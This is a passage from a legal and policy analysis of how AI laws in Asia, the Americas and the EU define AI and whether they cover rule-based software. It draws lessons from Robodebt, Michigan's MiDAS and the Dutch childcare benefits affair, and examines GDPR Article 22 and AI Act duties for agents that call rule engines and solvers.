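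A language model sold to the public with a proof checker falls under the generative AI measures because of the model. Whether the checker counts as a "related technology" is less clear, but Chinese courts can consider parts of a system other than the model. Sun and colleagues describe a criminal case in which the court blamed the developers of an app called AlienChat for obscene output because components they had built around the model elicited it.

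Each of these definitions applies to one set of rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI, which supports research and calls for better risk monitoring. The article doesn't define AI, so it provides no broader test of whether symbolic systems count as AI.

### Technique lists in Canada and Brazil

Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have covered systems that process data related to human activities, at least partly autonomously, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The systems would have had to use "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique".

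On the wide reading, the last two words of that list made the named techniques only examples, so the benefits engine would have met the definition because it decides claims without a clerk. Unlike the annex in the EU's 2021 proposal, such a list never needs updating, but developers can't tell from it which methods are excluded.

Courts can read such phrases more narrowly, because a common rule of interpretation limits general words at the end of a list to things of the same kind as those named. That kind is hard to identify here because a genetic algorithm doesn't have to learn from past data. It starts with many candidate solutions, scores them, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. The chess program and the solver belong with the three techniques if the shared feature is finding an answer the programmers didn't write down. But if it is gradual improvement through feedback, a minimax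 search doesn't qualify, because it makes the same calculation every time.

The reference to human activities added a separate requirement. A solver that allocated pupils would have met it, but one that checked a chip design might not have, even if both ran the same algorithm.

In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed replacing the list with a definition closer to the OECD's, covering systems that use a model to make inferences. Neither version became law, because the bill lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. Canada's directive on automated decisions in the federal government didn't depend on the bill.

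Brazil also moved away from naming techniques. Bill 2338, introduced in the Senate in 2023, originally referred to machine learning and to "logic and knowledge representation", which left room for expert systems. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 follows the OECD's definition instead. It covers machine-based systems that infer, from the data or information they receive, how to generate results. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

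The deletion doesn't show that the senators wanted to exclude symbolic systems, since they dropped machine learning from the definition too. But it removed the words that most clearly covered expert systems. Whether a developer's expert system is covered now depends on "infer", which raises the same doubts as it does in Europe.

### The six test systems

In the table, "Yes" and "No" mean that the legal wording is clear, while every other answer depends on interpretation. The answers for China's 2022 rules and the UK investment rules are for a company that uses the same technique for a covered purpose, such as ranking posts or detecting cyber attacks.

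| Definition | Benefits engine | Expert system | Chess program | Solver / proof checker | Credit scorecard | Language model with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Probably / unclear | Probably | Yes |
| South Korea, in force 2026 | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Probably / unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Vietnam, in force 2026 | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear / probably not | Unclear | Probably |
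| UK white paper, 2023 | No | No | No | No / no | Probably | Yes |
| UK investment rules, 2021 | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Unclear / probably not | Probably | Yes |
| China, recommendation rules, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes / probably not | Yes | Yes |
| China, generative AI rules, 2023 | No | No | No | No / no | No | Yes, if offered to the public |
| Canada, Bill C-27 (lapsed) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear / unclear | Yes | Yes |
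| Brazil, Senate text, 2024 | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Probably / unclear | Probably | Yes |

Very small changes in wording would alter whether these definitions cover the expert system. If the UK's investment rules said "training" instead of "programming or training", they would not cover it. If Vietnam's definition said that an AI system "may" adapt, it probably would. Without the words "another technique", Canada's bill would have covered some search-based software, because it named genetic algorithms, but no program that only applied hand-written rules.

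Whether the benefits engine is covered depends less on such details, because nobody has fixed how much judgement or inference is enough. Only China's 2022 rules clearly include its technique, because they have no test for judgement or inference. But they apply only to online information services, so they don't cover a Chinese welfare office that runs the engine internally.

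## Which laws apply when a rule-based system is not legally AI?

A rule engine that isn't legally AI must still comply with data protection law, administrative law and other laws that apply regardless of technique. Most of these laws give people rights over a decision an organisation has already made, whereas the AI Act requires providers to test and document high-risk systems before selling them. Scandals in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands show how much damage simple rules can do without such checks.

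### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and demanded repayment if the two didn't match. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If a recipient didn't supply payslips or similar evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights. This method, called income averaging, is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight.

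Suppose a student receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for half a year, during which she earns nothing, and then works for the other half at A$2,000 a fortnight. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, so her average over 26 fortnights is A$1,000. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system would calculate an overpayment of

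0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 per fortnight,

or A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights on benefits. In fact she owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed.

The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, but the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000. After the Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

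The royal commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The software did what its designers intended, and the inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the method was legal. Better programming alone would therefore not have prevented the harm.

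### MiDAS: wages spread over a quarter

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. According to Government Technology, it decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some dating back to 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

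Averaging was again one cause, because employers reported wages by the quarter while people claimed benefits by the week. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 of earnings in every week of her claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also reviewed a separate group of cases, in which staff had had some involvement. Averaged quarterly wages featured in 72% of the reversals it had made in that group by May 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

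MiDAS also sent claimants a questionnaire and automatically found fraud if they didn't answer within ten days, according to *Cahoo v. SAS*, a federal appeals court's 2019 ruling in a lawsuit over the system. This rule helps explain why the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found, in its final review, that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 93% error rate therefore applies to findings of fraud, and the rate for findings of overpayment must have been lower.

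The final review covered about 62,800 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed roughly 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). It reversed 44% of the 22,589 cases that an investigator had worked on. These figures imply that it reversed about 85% of the cases that the computer had decided alone.

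### The Dutch affair: a learned model and a harsh rule

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, over 20,000 parents were wrongly labelled as fraudsters, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The affair involved both machine learning and rigid rules. The learned part was a risk model that the tax authority used from April 2013 to July 2020 to find applications that might contain errors or fraud. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model learned which signals mattered and gave people on low incomes higher risk scores. The authority also used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) and its press release. The model did only the first screening, and officials then examined the claims with the highest scores, according to an article in the AI Incident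 Database.

For years the tax authority and the courts treated the childcare allowance as all or nothing. A parent who received €9,000 towards childcare costing €10,000, but could prove payment of only €800 of her €1,000 share, might have to repay the whole €9,000. This was a legal rule, not one learned by a model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

The model influenced which families officials investigated. A fairer model would have spread the investigations differently, but the families it selected would have faced the same ruinous demands, because the repayment rule determined how much they lost.

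Of these systems, only the Dutch risk model clearly meets the EU's current definition of an AI system, because it learned from data. It would probably also be high-risk, since it profiled people who had applied for public benefits. Robodebt and the MiDAS rules that produced the false findings would be outside the AI Act, because people wrote all of their rules and the software applied them mechanically. The European Commission lists averaging among its examples of excluded software. A program that only applied the Dutch repayment rule would also be outside the Act.

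### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data, whether a neural network or a spreadsheet processes it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers a rule engine that refuses a benefits claim without a clerk's involvement, and a solver that allocates school places.

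An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Welfare offices will often rely on this exception. German social law, for example, lets agencies issue fully automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A claimant's right to a human reviewer may therefore depend more on national law than on Article 22.

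The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let organisations avoid the rule by having a person sign off on whatever the computer produced. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, neither company would have owed her a full explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

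The Court didn't need to decide whether the score was AI, so a scorecard with points chosen by a committee would be treated the same way. EU Law Radar argues that under the SCHUFA test "a human signature at the bottom of the report proves very little". That seems right for someone who only approves the output. It is less clear for the Michigan investigators, who may have relied on MiDAS to very different degrees. The Dutch model is a harder case still, because a high score led to an investigation, and a court might not consider an investigation a significant effect in itself.

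In February 2025 the Court explained what people can learn about such decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as too low. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions like this. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

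Simple rule engines can meet this standard easily. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. If the limit for a supplement is a weekly income of €200 and the applicant has €220, the agency can say that an income below €200 would have met the condition. A system with a thousand interacting rules takes more work to explain, and a printout of all the rules would not be a useful explanation.

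### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, complained that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions. The proposed text replaced the right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement that organisations may make them, but only on the same three grounds as before.

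The change to the contract exception would have had more practical effect. Under the proposal, automating a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. An online lender could then refuse applicants automatically without showing that its staff couldn't assess the applications themselves.

Member states resisted the rewording. Their first compromise dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again included a revised Article 22, which restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. Its explanatory recital still accepted the Commission's point about contracts. In June, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft that largely kept an earlier committee text's safeguards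 on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

None of this is law yet. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree. The package is separate from the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July.

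### Canada's directive names rule-based systems

Canada's rules for government decisions are more demanding. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It lists rules-based systems first among its example techniques, ahead of regression and machine learning. The directive would clearly cover a federal department that used the benefits engine, even if a clerk made the final decision. Article 22 and California's privacy rules can both exclude such cases.

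Before using a system, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. The department must also test the data and the system for bias, monitor the results, consult its lawyers from the start, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge a decision. From Level II upwards, outside or independent experts must review the system. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

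The directive would have required steps that might have exposed Robodebt's flaw. Officials would have had to consult lawyers about averaging, and outsiders could have read the assessment before the first debt notice went out. But the directive is an internal government policy, so a department that ignores it faces administrative consequences, not fines. Because Australian officials had already disregarded legal warnings, publication and peer review would probably have made more difference than another duty to consult lawyers.

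The directive doesn't apply to private companies or provincial governments. Within the federal government, it excludes national security systems and older systems that departments haven't changed.

### What a system outside the AI Act avoids

The AI Act puts most of its high-risk duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The GDPR puts its duties mainly on the organisation that uses the data. The table compares both with Canada's directive.

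| | AI Act, high-risk systems | GDPR | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers rule engines? | Only if they count as AI systems | Yes, if they process personal data | Yes, in federal administrative decisions |
| Check before use | Testing and a conformity assessment before sale | Impact assessment by the user, if the risk is high | Impact assessment, testing and, from Level II, peer review |
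| Technical documentation | Detailed file from the provider | No equivalent for the software | Records kept by the department |
| Public register | EU database, with some exceptions | None | Published impact assessments |
| Human involvement | Provider must design the system for human oversight | Right to human intervention in contract and consent cases | Final human decision at Levels III and IV |
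| Explanation | Article 86 | Article 15 | Duty to explain how and why a decision was made |

When a rule engine falls outside the AI Act, the lack of required testing before sale is probably the greatest loss for the people it affects. Robodebt's designers could have checked averaging on a sample of people with known fortnightly earnings, and they would have seen the error within days. The GDPR's impact assessment also comes before use, but it focuses on how processing people's data could harm them and doesn't require the accuracy tests that the AI Act does. Technical documentation matters most after something goes wrong, because courts and inspectors can use it to find out which rule caused the error. Registration lets journalists and advocates learn that a system exists.

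The loss is smaller than this list suggests, because providers of benefits systems check their own compliance, with no review by an outside body. Officials determined to launch an unlawful system could have written a favourable assessment and registered it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Inside Global Tech, the right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects. The customer in the Bulgarian phone-bill dispute relied on this article. The article will have little practical effect before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

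Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, Article 86 applies only to high-risk AI, but it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If a clerk refuses a benefit after properly considering a recommendation from a learned model, the claimant can use Article 86. If the recommendation came from a rule engine, Article 86 doesn't apply, and the GDPR right probably doesn't either, because the decision wasn't solely automated. The claimant would then have to rely on the agency's general duty to give reasons, which may not require it to explain how the software works.

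### Do other laws already cover such software?

A reasonable argument for leaving human-written rules outside the AI Act is that other laws already cover them. Agencies have to follow the law whether or not they use a computer. A wrong debt is unlawful under administrative law, unequal treatment is unlawful under discrimination law, and dangerous products are subject to safety and liability rules. Courts can also usually inspect human-written rules more easily than a neural network. On this argument, a second layer of regulation would add costs without prohibiting anything new.

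Robodebt suggests that existing law can prohibit the harm a rule-based system causes without being enough to stop it. Tribunals struck down income averaging in many individual cases and several oversight agencies investigated the scheme, yet it ran until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunals didn't publish these first-level decisions, and the government didn't appeal them to the level where a published ruling might have stopped the scheme. Successful claimants therefore escaped their debts, but the system kept sending notices to other people.

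In Michigan, appeals helped people who used them. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions they heard on appeal. But the 44,000 findings that the agency later reversed were all against people who hadn't appealed. Lawsuits brought wider changes, including a 2017 federal court agreement that barred a return to computer-only fraud findings. Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court confirmed only in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional rights.

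Discrimination and data protection law worked better than administrative law in the Dutch affair. In December 2021, eight years after the risk model was introduced, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality. Under administrative law, the courts for years upheld the rule that caused the heaviest losses, and an AI law would not have corrected that rule either. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence for testing learned models before use, but weak evidence for extending the AI Act to rule-based software.

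Product law offers little help in any of the three cases. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, whatever technique it uses, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The directive would cover a wrongful debt notice only if it made someone ill. Software that an agency builds for itself may never be placed on the market, in which case the directive would not apply.

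EU medical device law covers diagnostic software such as the medical expert system, whether or not it uses machine learning. An independent body must usually assess such software before sale. Excluding the system from the AI Act would therefore remove some duties but leave strong safety checks in place. Software for welfare, taxes and billing has no comparable regime.

The strongest argument for relying on existing law would therefore add checks to administrative law instead of widening the definition of AI. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt favoured this approach. Its 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. It also recommended that agencies explain their automated processes in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. One line of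 division would have been enough for such experts to find the problem with Robodebt.

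## What happens to oversight when an AI agent calls conventional software?

An AI agent works towards a goal over several steps and acts through other programs, many of them conventional. Suppose a vendor sells a benefits office an agent built around a language model, together with a hand-written rule engine and a solver. The office uses the agent to decide claims for a supplement for people over 66 with a weekly income below €200. A 67-year-old claimant encloses a letter showing that her pension is €820 a month.

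1. The agent reads the claim and the letter and turns them into an age and a weekly income.
2. The rule engine compares the two numbers with the limits and returns "grant" or "refuse".
3. The solver checks that result against a version of the statute written in logic.
4. The agent writes the decision to the agency's database.

Her monthly income of €820 is about €189 a week (820 × 12 / 52), so she qualifies for the supplement. But the agent divides the monthly amount by four and gets €205. The rule engine refuses her claim, which is the correct result for an income of €205 a week. The solver receives the same figure, adds the condition that she is entitled to the supplement, and reaches a contradiction, which confirms the refusal. Both conventional programs worked correctly, but she loses the money because neither received the letter.

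| Step | Is the component AI alone under EU law? | Is it part of the larger AI system? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the claim | Yes | Yes | The vendor; the language model's developer has separate duties for the model |
| Applying the rules | No | Yes, if the vendor supplies the engine; disputed if the agency already owned it | The vendor for the product, with help from the engine's supplier |
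| Checking the result | Probably | As for the rule engine | The vendor for the product |
| Recording the decision | No | The agent's power to write, yes; the database itself, probably not | The vendor for the agent's actions, the agency for the database and the decision |

Deciding benefit claims is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the vendor will have heavy duties from December 2027, even if a clerk approves each decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the high-risk rules require human oversight, and a provider can't escape those rules just by adding it.

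### Where the model ends and the system begins

The AI Act gives different duties to developers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. Responsibility for a fault can therefore depend on whether it is in the model or elsewhere in the system.

Sun and colleagues propose a boundary between the AI model and the AI system for products based on neural networks. In their proposal, the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which is the exact calculation that uses those parameters to turn an input into an output. The system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

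Under this definition, the model includes a chatbot's trained weights and any adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that developers attach to the model. It excludes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and any database of documents that the chatbot can consult. A filter that screens the chatbot's answers may be part of the model if it is trained, but not if it consists of hand-written rules.

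In the benefits chain, the rule engine and the solver are therefore outside the model. If the vendor fixes the income error by adding "multiply monthly amounts by 12 and divide by 52" to the standing instructions, that changes the system but not the model. Retraining the language model on correctly converted letters would change both.

This boundary is practical because developers can document it. The industry's labels have also shifted from models to systems. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" from GPT-4 onwards, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7.

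But they leave open whether the tools available to an agent are part of its system. For regulation in general, they suggest asking whether something is a separable unit under a different organisation's control. Under that test, an engine that the vendor ships inside its product would be part of the AI system, while one that the agency bought ten years ago and its clerks still use would be separate.

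The European Commission instead looks at influence on the decision. Paragraph 75 of its draft treats several linked AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so that developers can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system up. The same applies to agents that interact "through linked actions". Read literally, the paragraph doesn't cover the rule engine, because it only combines AI systems with each other and the engine isn't one. Yet the Commission also refers to "components" and the overall configuration, and its concern about splitting systems up applies equally to hand-written parts. Since the engine's output decides the claim, the better view is that the engine is part of the system, regardless of who owns it.

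A vendor that rejects this view still has to document the connection if its system is high-risk, because Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to describe how the system interacts with software that is not part of it.

### Who answers for the chain?

The vendor is the provider of the product, and the agency is its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text of the amended article on the value chain, lists three ways the agency would become the provider: putting its own name on the high-risk system, making a substantial modification to it, or giving a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

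An agency that builds the chain itself, by connecting a general-purpose assistant to its own rule engine, gives the assistant a new high-risk purpose. The assistant's original provider must then cooperate. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this cooperation includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

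However, the European Commission writes in its draft that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. In that case the assistant would count as high-risk from the start, and its developer would have the provider's duties before any agency bought it.

The article fits badly when nobody chooses the purpose. An employee might ask a general assistant to clear a backlog of claims, and the assistant might find the rule engine on the network, run the claims through it and record the results. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers the provision on new purposes ill-suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The agency is the obvious candidate for responsibility because it gave the assistant access to the database. But responsibility under the article depends on who modified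 the intended purpose, and granting access isn't clearly a modification.

Schnurr also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers. He wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, which had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, and such companies have an interest in where the threshold is set. The concern is still reasonable, since an employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a CV has not obviously built a recruitment system.

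Suppliers of components have lighter duties. In the benefits chain, the written agreement that the Act requires between the vendor and the rule engine's supplier could cover how the engine rounds amounts, how it handles missing values and how soon it reflects legal changes. The exemption for open-source tools doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms. They will have to suit many arrangements, because real value chains are "often far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026).

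### When a new tool makes a new system

A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's assessed purpose. The definition concerns the whole system, so a change to a hand-written part can qualify.

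Three changes to the benefits chain show how this works:

- The legislature raises the income limit from €200 to €210, and the engine's supplier updates the number. The vendor can plan for annual changes like this, so the modification is not substantial.
- The vendor removes the solver to make decisions faster. Unless the first assessment allowed for this, it is probably substantial, because the system loses a check on its accuracy.
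- The agency connects a tool that reclaims past overpayments from people's wages. If the vendor's assessment covered only new claims, the purpose has changed and the agency becomes the provider.

Schnurr says the changes that can affect compliance include those involving external tools, replaced guardrails and the software that lets a model plan and act. He also notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make their first assessment, since a broader one leaves fewer later changes that count as unplanned.

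Some faults arise only when components interact. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate, but the second then receives scores unlike those its developers tested it on. Its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

The same thing can happen with conventional software. If the rule engine's supplier switches the income field from weekly to monthly amounts and the agent keeps sending weekly ones, almost every pensioner will seem poor enough for the supplement, even though the agent and the engine would each pass their own tests.

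Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, offers a stricter test for when an updated system is still the same one. It must have the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and it must meet those requirements to the same overall degree. Replacing the solver with an equally good one would leave the benefits chain the same system, but dropping a required check would not. If the test is taken literally, an update that made the agent better at reading letters would also create a new system, unless the provider had planned for it. The Act's test is more practical because it depends only on compliance and purpose.

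### Regulating the whole chain or only the learned part

The EU's high-risk duties cover the whole AI system, though a vendor could argue that the software tools an agent calls are not part of that system. The White House memorandum for US federal agencies comes closer to regulating only the learned part. What each duty achieves depends on which approach is used.

| Duty | Whole chain | Learned part only |
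|---|---|---|
| Logging | The figures from the letter, the version of the rules, the solver's result and the database entry | The figures from the letter, the agent's requests to the tools and their replies |
| Testing | Compare finished decisions with correct ones | Compare the agent's figures with the letters |
| Human oversight | A person can stop or reverse the decision | A person can correct the agent's figures |
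| Incident reports | A fault in any component can require a report | Only a fault involving the agent can |

The €205 error would appear in the logs under both approaches, because the language model made it. But if the rule engine still used last year's limit, a log of the learned part would show only a correct income and an unexplained refusal. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which version of the rules the engine had used.

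Suppose that the agent misreads 2,000 of 100,000 claims badly enough to change the result. Suppose also that one programmer wrote both the rule engine and the solver's version of the statute, and made the same mistake in each, which causes a wrong decision in 1% of the 98,000 claims that the agent reads correctly. A test of the learned part can find the 2,000 misread claims, while a test of the whole chain can also find the 980 wrong decisions that the solver approves because its version of the statute contains the same mistake.

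The words "formally verified" next to a refusal could weaken human oversight by making a clerk less likely to open the letter. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. Under the narrow approach, a vendor could warn clerks about the language model without explaining how little the solver checks.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, if the AI system causes them "directly or indirectly". If a rule in the engine caused foreign pensioners to be unlawfully refused, the vendor would have to report the refusals under the whole-chain approach. Under the narrow approach, it could argue that it had no duty to report them because the language model had read every letter correctly.

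Regulating the whole chain has drawbacks. Clerks can use the same rule engine without any duties under the AI Act, so connecting an agent brings old code under new rules. A vendor might leave out the solver to avoid paperwork, which would make the decisions less reliable. EU product guidance reduces the work required for later changes, because a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. Regulating the whole chain is still the better approach for high-risk systems, because the Act classifies a system by its purpose, and in this chain the language model can't decide a claim without the engine.

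### A conventional workflow that calls a language model

Suppose the agency keeps a conventional workflow and calls a language model for one narrow step. The model's service is still an AI system, but it may be exempt from the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) exempts systems in sensitive fields that only perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment, improve finished human work or detect patterns in past decisions. The provider must document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database.

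In its draft, the European Commission applies these conditions to benefits. A model that translates applications is exempt, as is one that summarises medical reports for a case handler who also reviews the relevant information in them. A model that flags possible fraud for investigation is high-risk, because flagging can delay or stop a payment. A chatbot is exempt if it tells the case handler an applicant's age, but not if it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility.

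Turning the pension letter into a weekly income is harder to classify. Recital 53 of the Act lists converting unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task. But if no clerk checks the figure, the model's €205 leads directly to the refusal. In paragraph 76 of the draft, the Commission limits the exemption to functions that are separable and do not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence a case. The conversion should therefore count as high-risk in a fully automated workflow. The exemption for translation is also doubtful in such a workflow, since a model that translated "monthly" as "weekly" would turn €820 a month into €820 a week, far above the income limit.

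A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling includes evaluating someone's economic situation from personal data. Predicting from a claimant's income whether they will need long-term support would be such an evaluation, but copying the income from a letter probably isn't.

A wrong conversion causes the claimant the same refusal whichever program calls the other, and the direction of the call shouldn't decide the legal result. If the narrow step is exempt, the surrounding rule engine stays outside the AI Act. If the step is high-risk, the reasons for regulating the whole chain apply as they did to the agent.

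### A verified gate as a "safety component"

Engineers can place a gate, written as conventional software, between an agent and the world to block unsafe actions. Suppose an agent plans the movements of a factory robot, and a hand-written gate checks every command. If a sensor reports a person nearby, the gate rejects any command that would move the robot's arm faster than 0.25 metres a second. The engineers use formal verification to prove that the gate blocks every command that breaks this rule.

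Under the AI Act, a safety component is a part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or would endanger the health and safety of people or property if it failed. Since the July 2026 amendment, the first test has depended on whether the component's "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" of this kind, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The gate meets this test, and it meets the second because a broken gate could let the arm hit someone.

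High-risk duties apply only to AI systems, and the gate is not one because people wrote its rules. Machinery safety law applies to it instead. If the sensor used a trained vision model to detect people, that model would be an AI safety component. The European Commission includes an almost identical system among its examples for machinery. The model would be high-risk if the law required an independent assessment of the product.

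The gate may matter more for the agent's classification than for the gate's own. In the draft, the European Commission applies the failure test to the particular product and treats the product's architecture as key evidence. For example, an AI system that improves a gas heater's efficiency is a safety component if the heater's design allows a fault to cause an explosion. By the same reasoning, if the gate blocks every dangerous movement, the agent's mistakes no longer endanger anyone, and its provider could argue that the agent isn't a safety component.

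That argument holds only if the specification is adequate. The proof does not show that the sensor works, or that 0.25 metres a second is slow enough when the arm is holding a blade. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if the arm is carrying something hot above a worker. An authority should ask for evidence about the whole robot before accepting that a gate has made the agent harmless.

The amendment also excludes AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, automation and quality control. Such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger "health and safety". Unlike the main definition, this exception does not mention property. An AI system that only optimises routes in a warehouse therefore seems to be excluded if its failure could damage goods but not injure people. The exclusion will apply from 2 August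 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

A similar gate in the benefits chain could block every refusal that lacks a legal basis. It would not be a safety component, because the European Commission excludes "purely financial loss" from the failure test and protecting a claimant's income is not a safety function. The gate also could not change the benefits agent's classification, which depends on the agent's purpose. It could only help the provider meet the high-risk requirements, whereas a good gate in the factory might keep the agent there out of the high-risk category.

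### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

Laws with thresholds for training compute can miss ability that tools and search add afterwards. Suppose a language model finds a correct proof with probability p on each attempt, and a proof checker recognises it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

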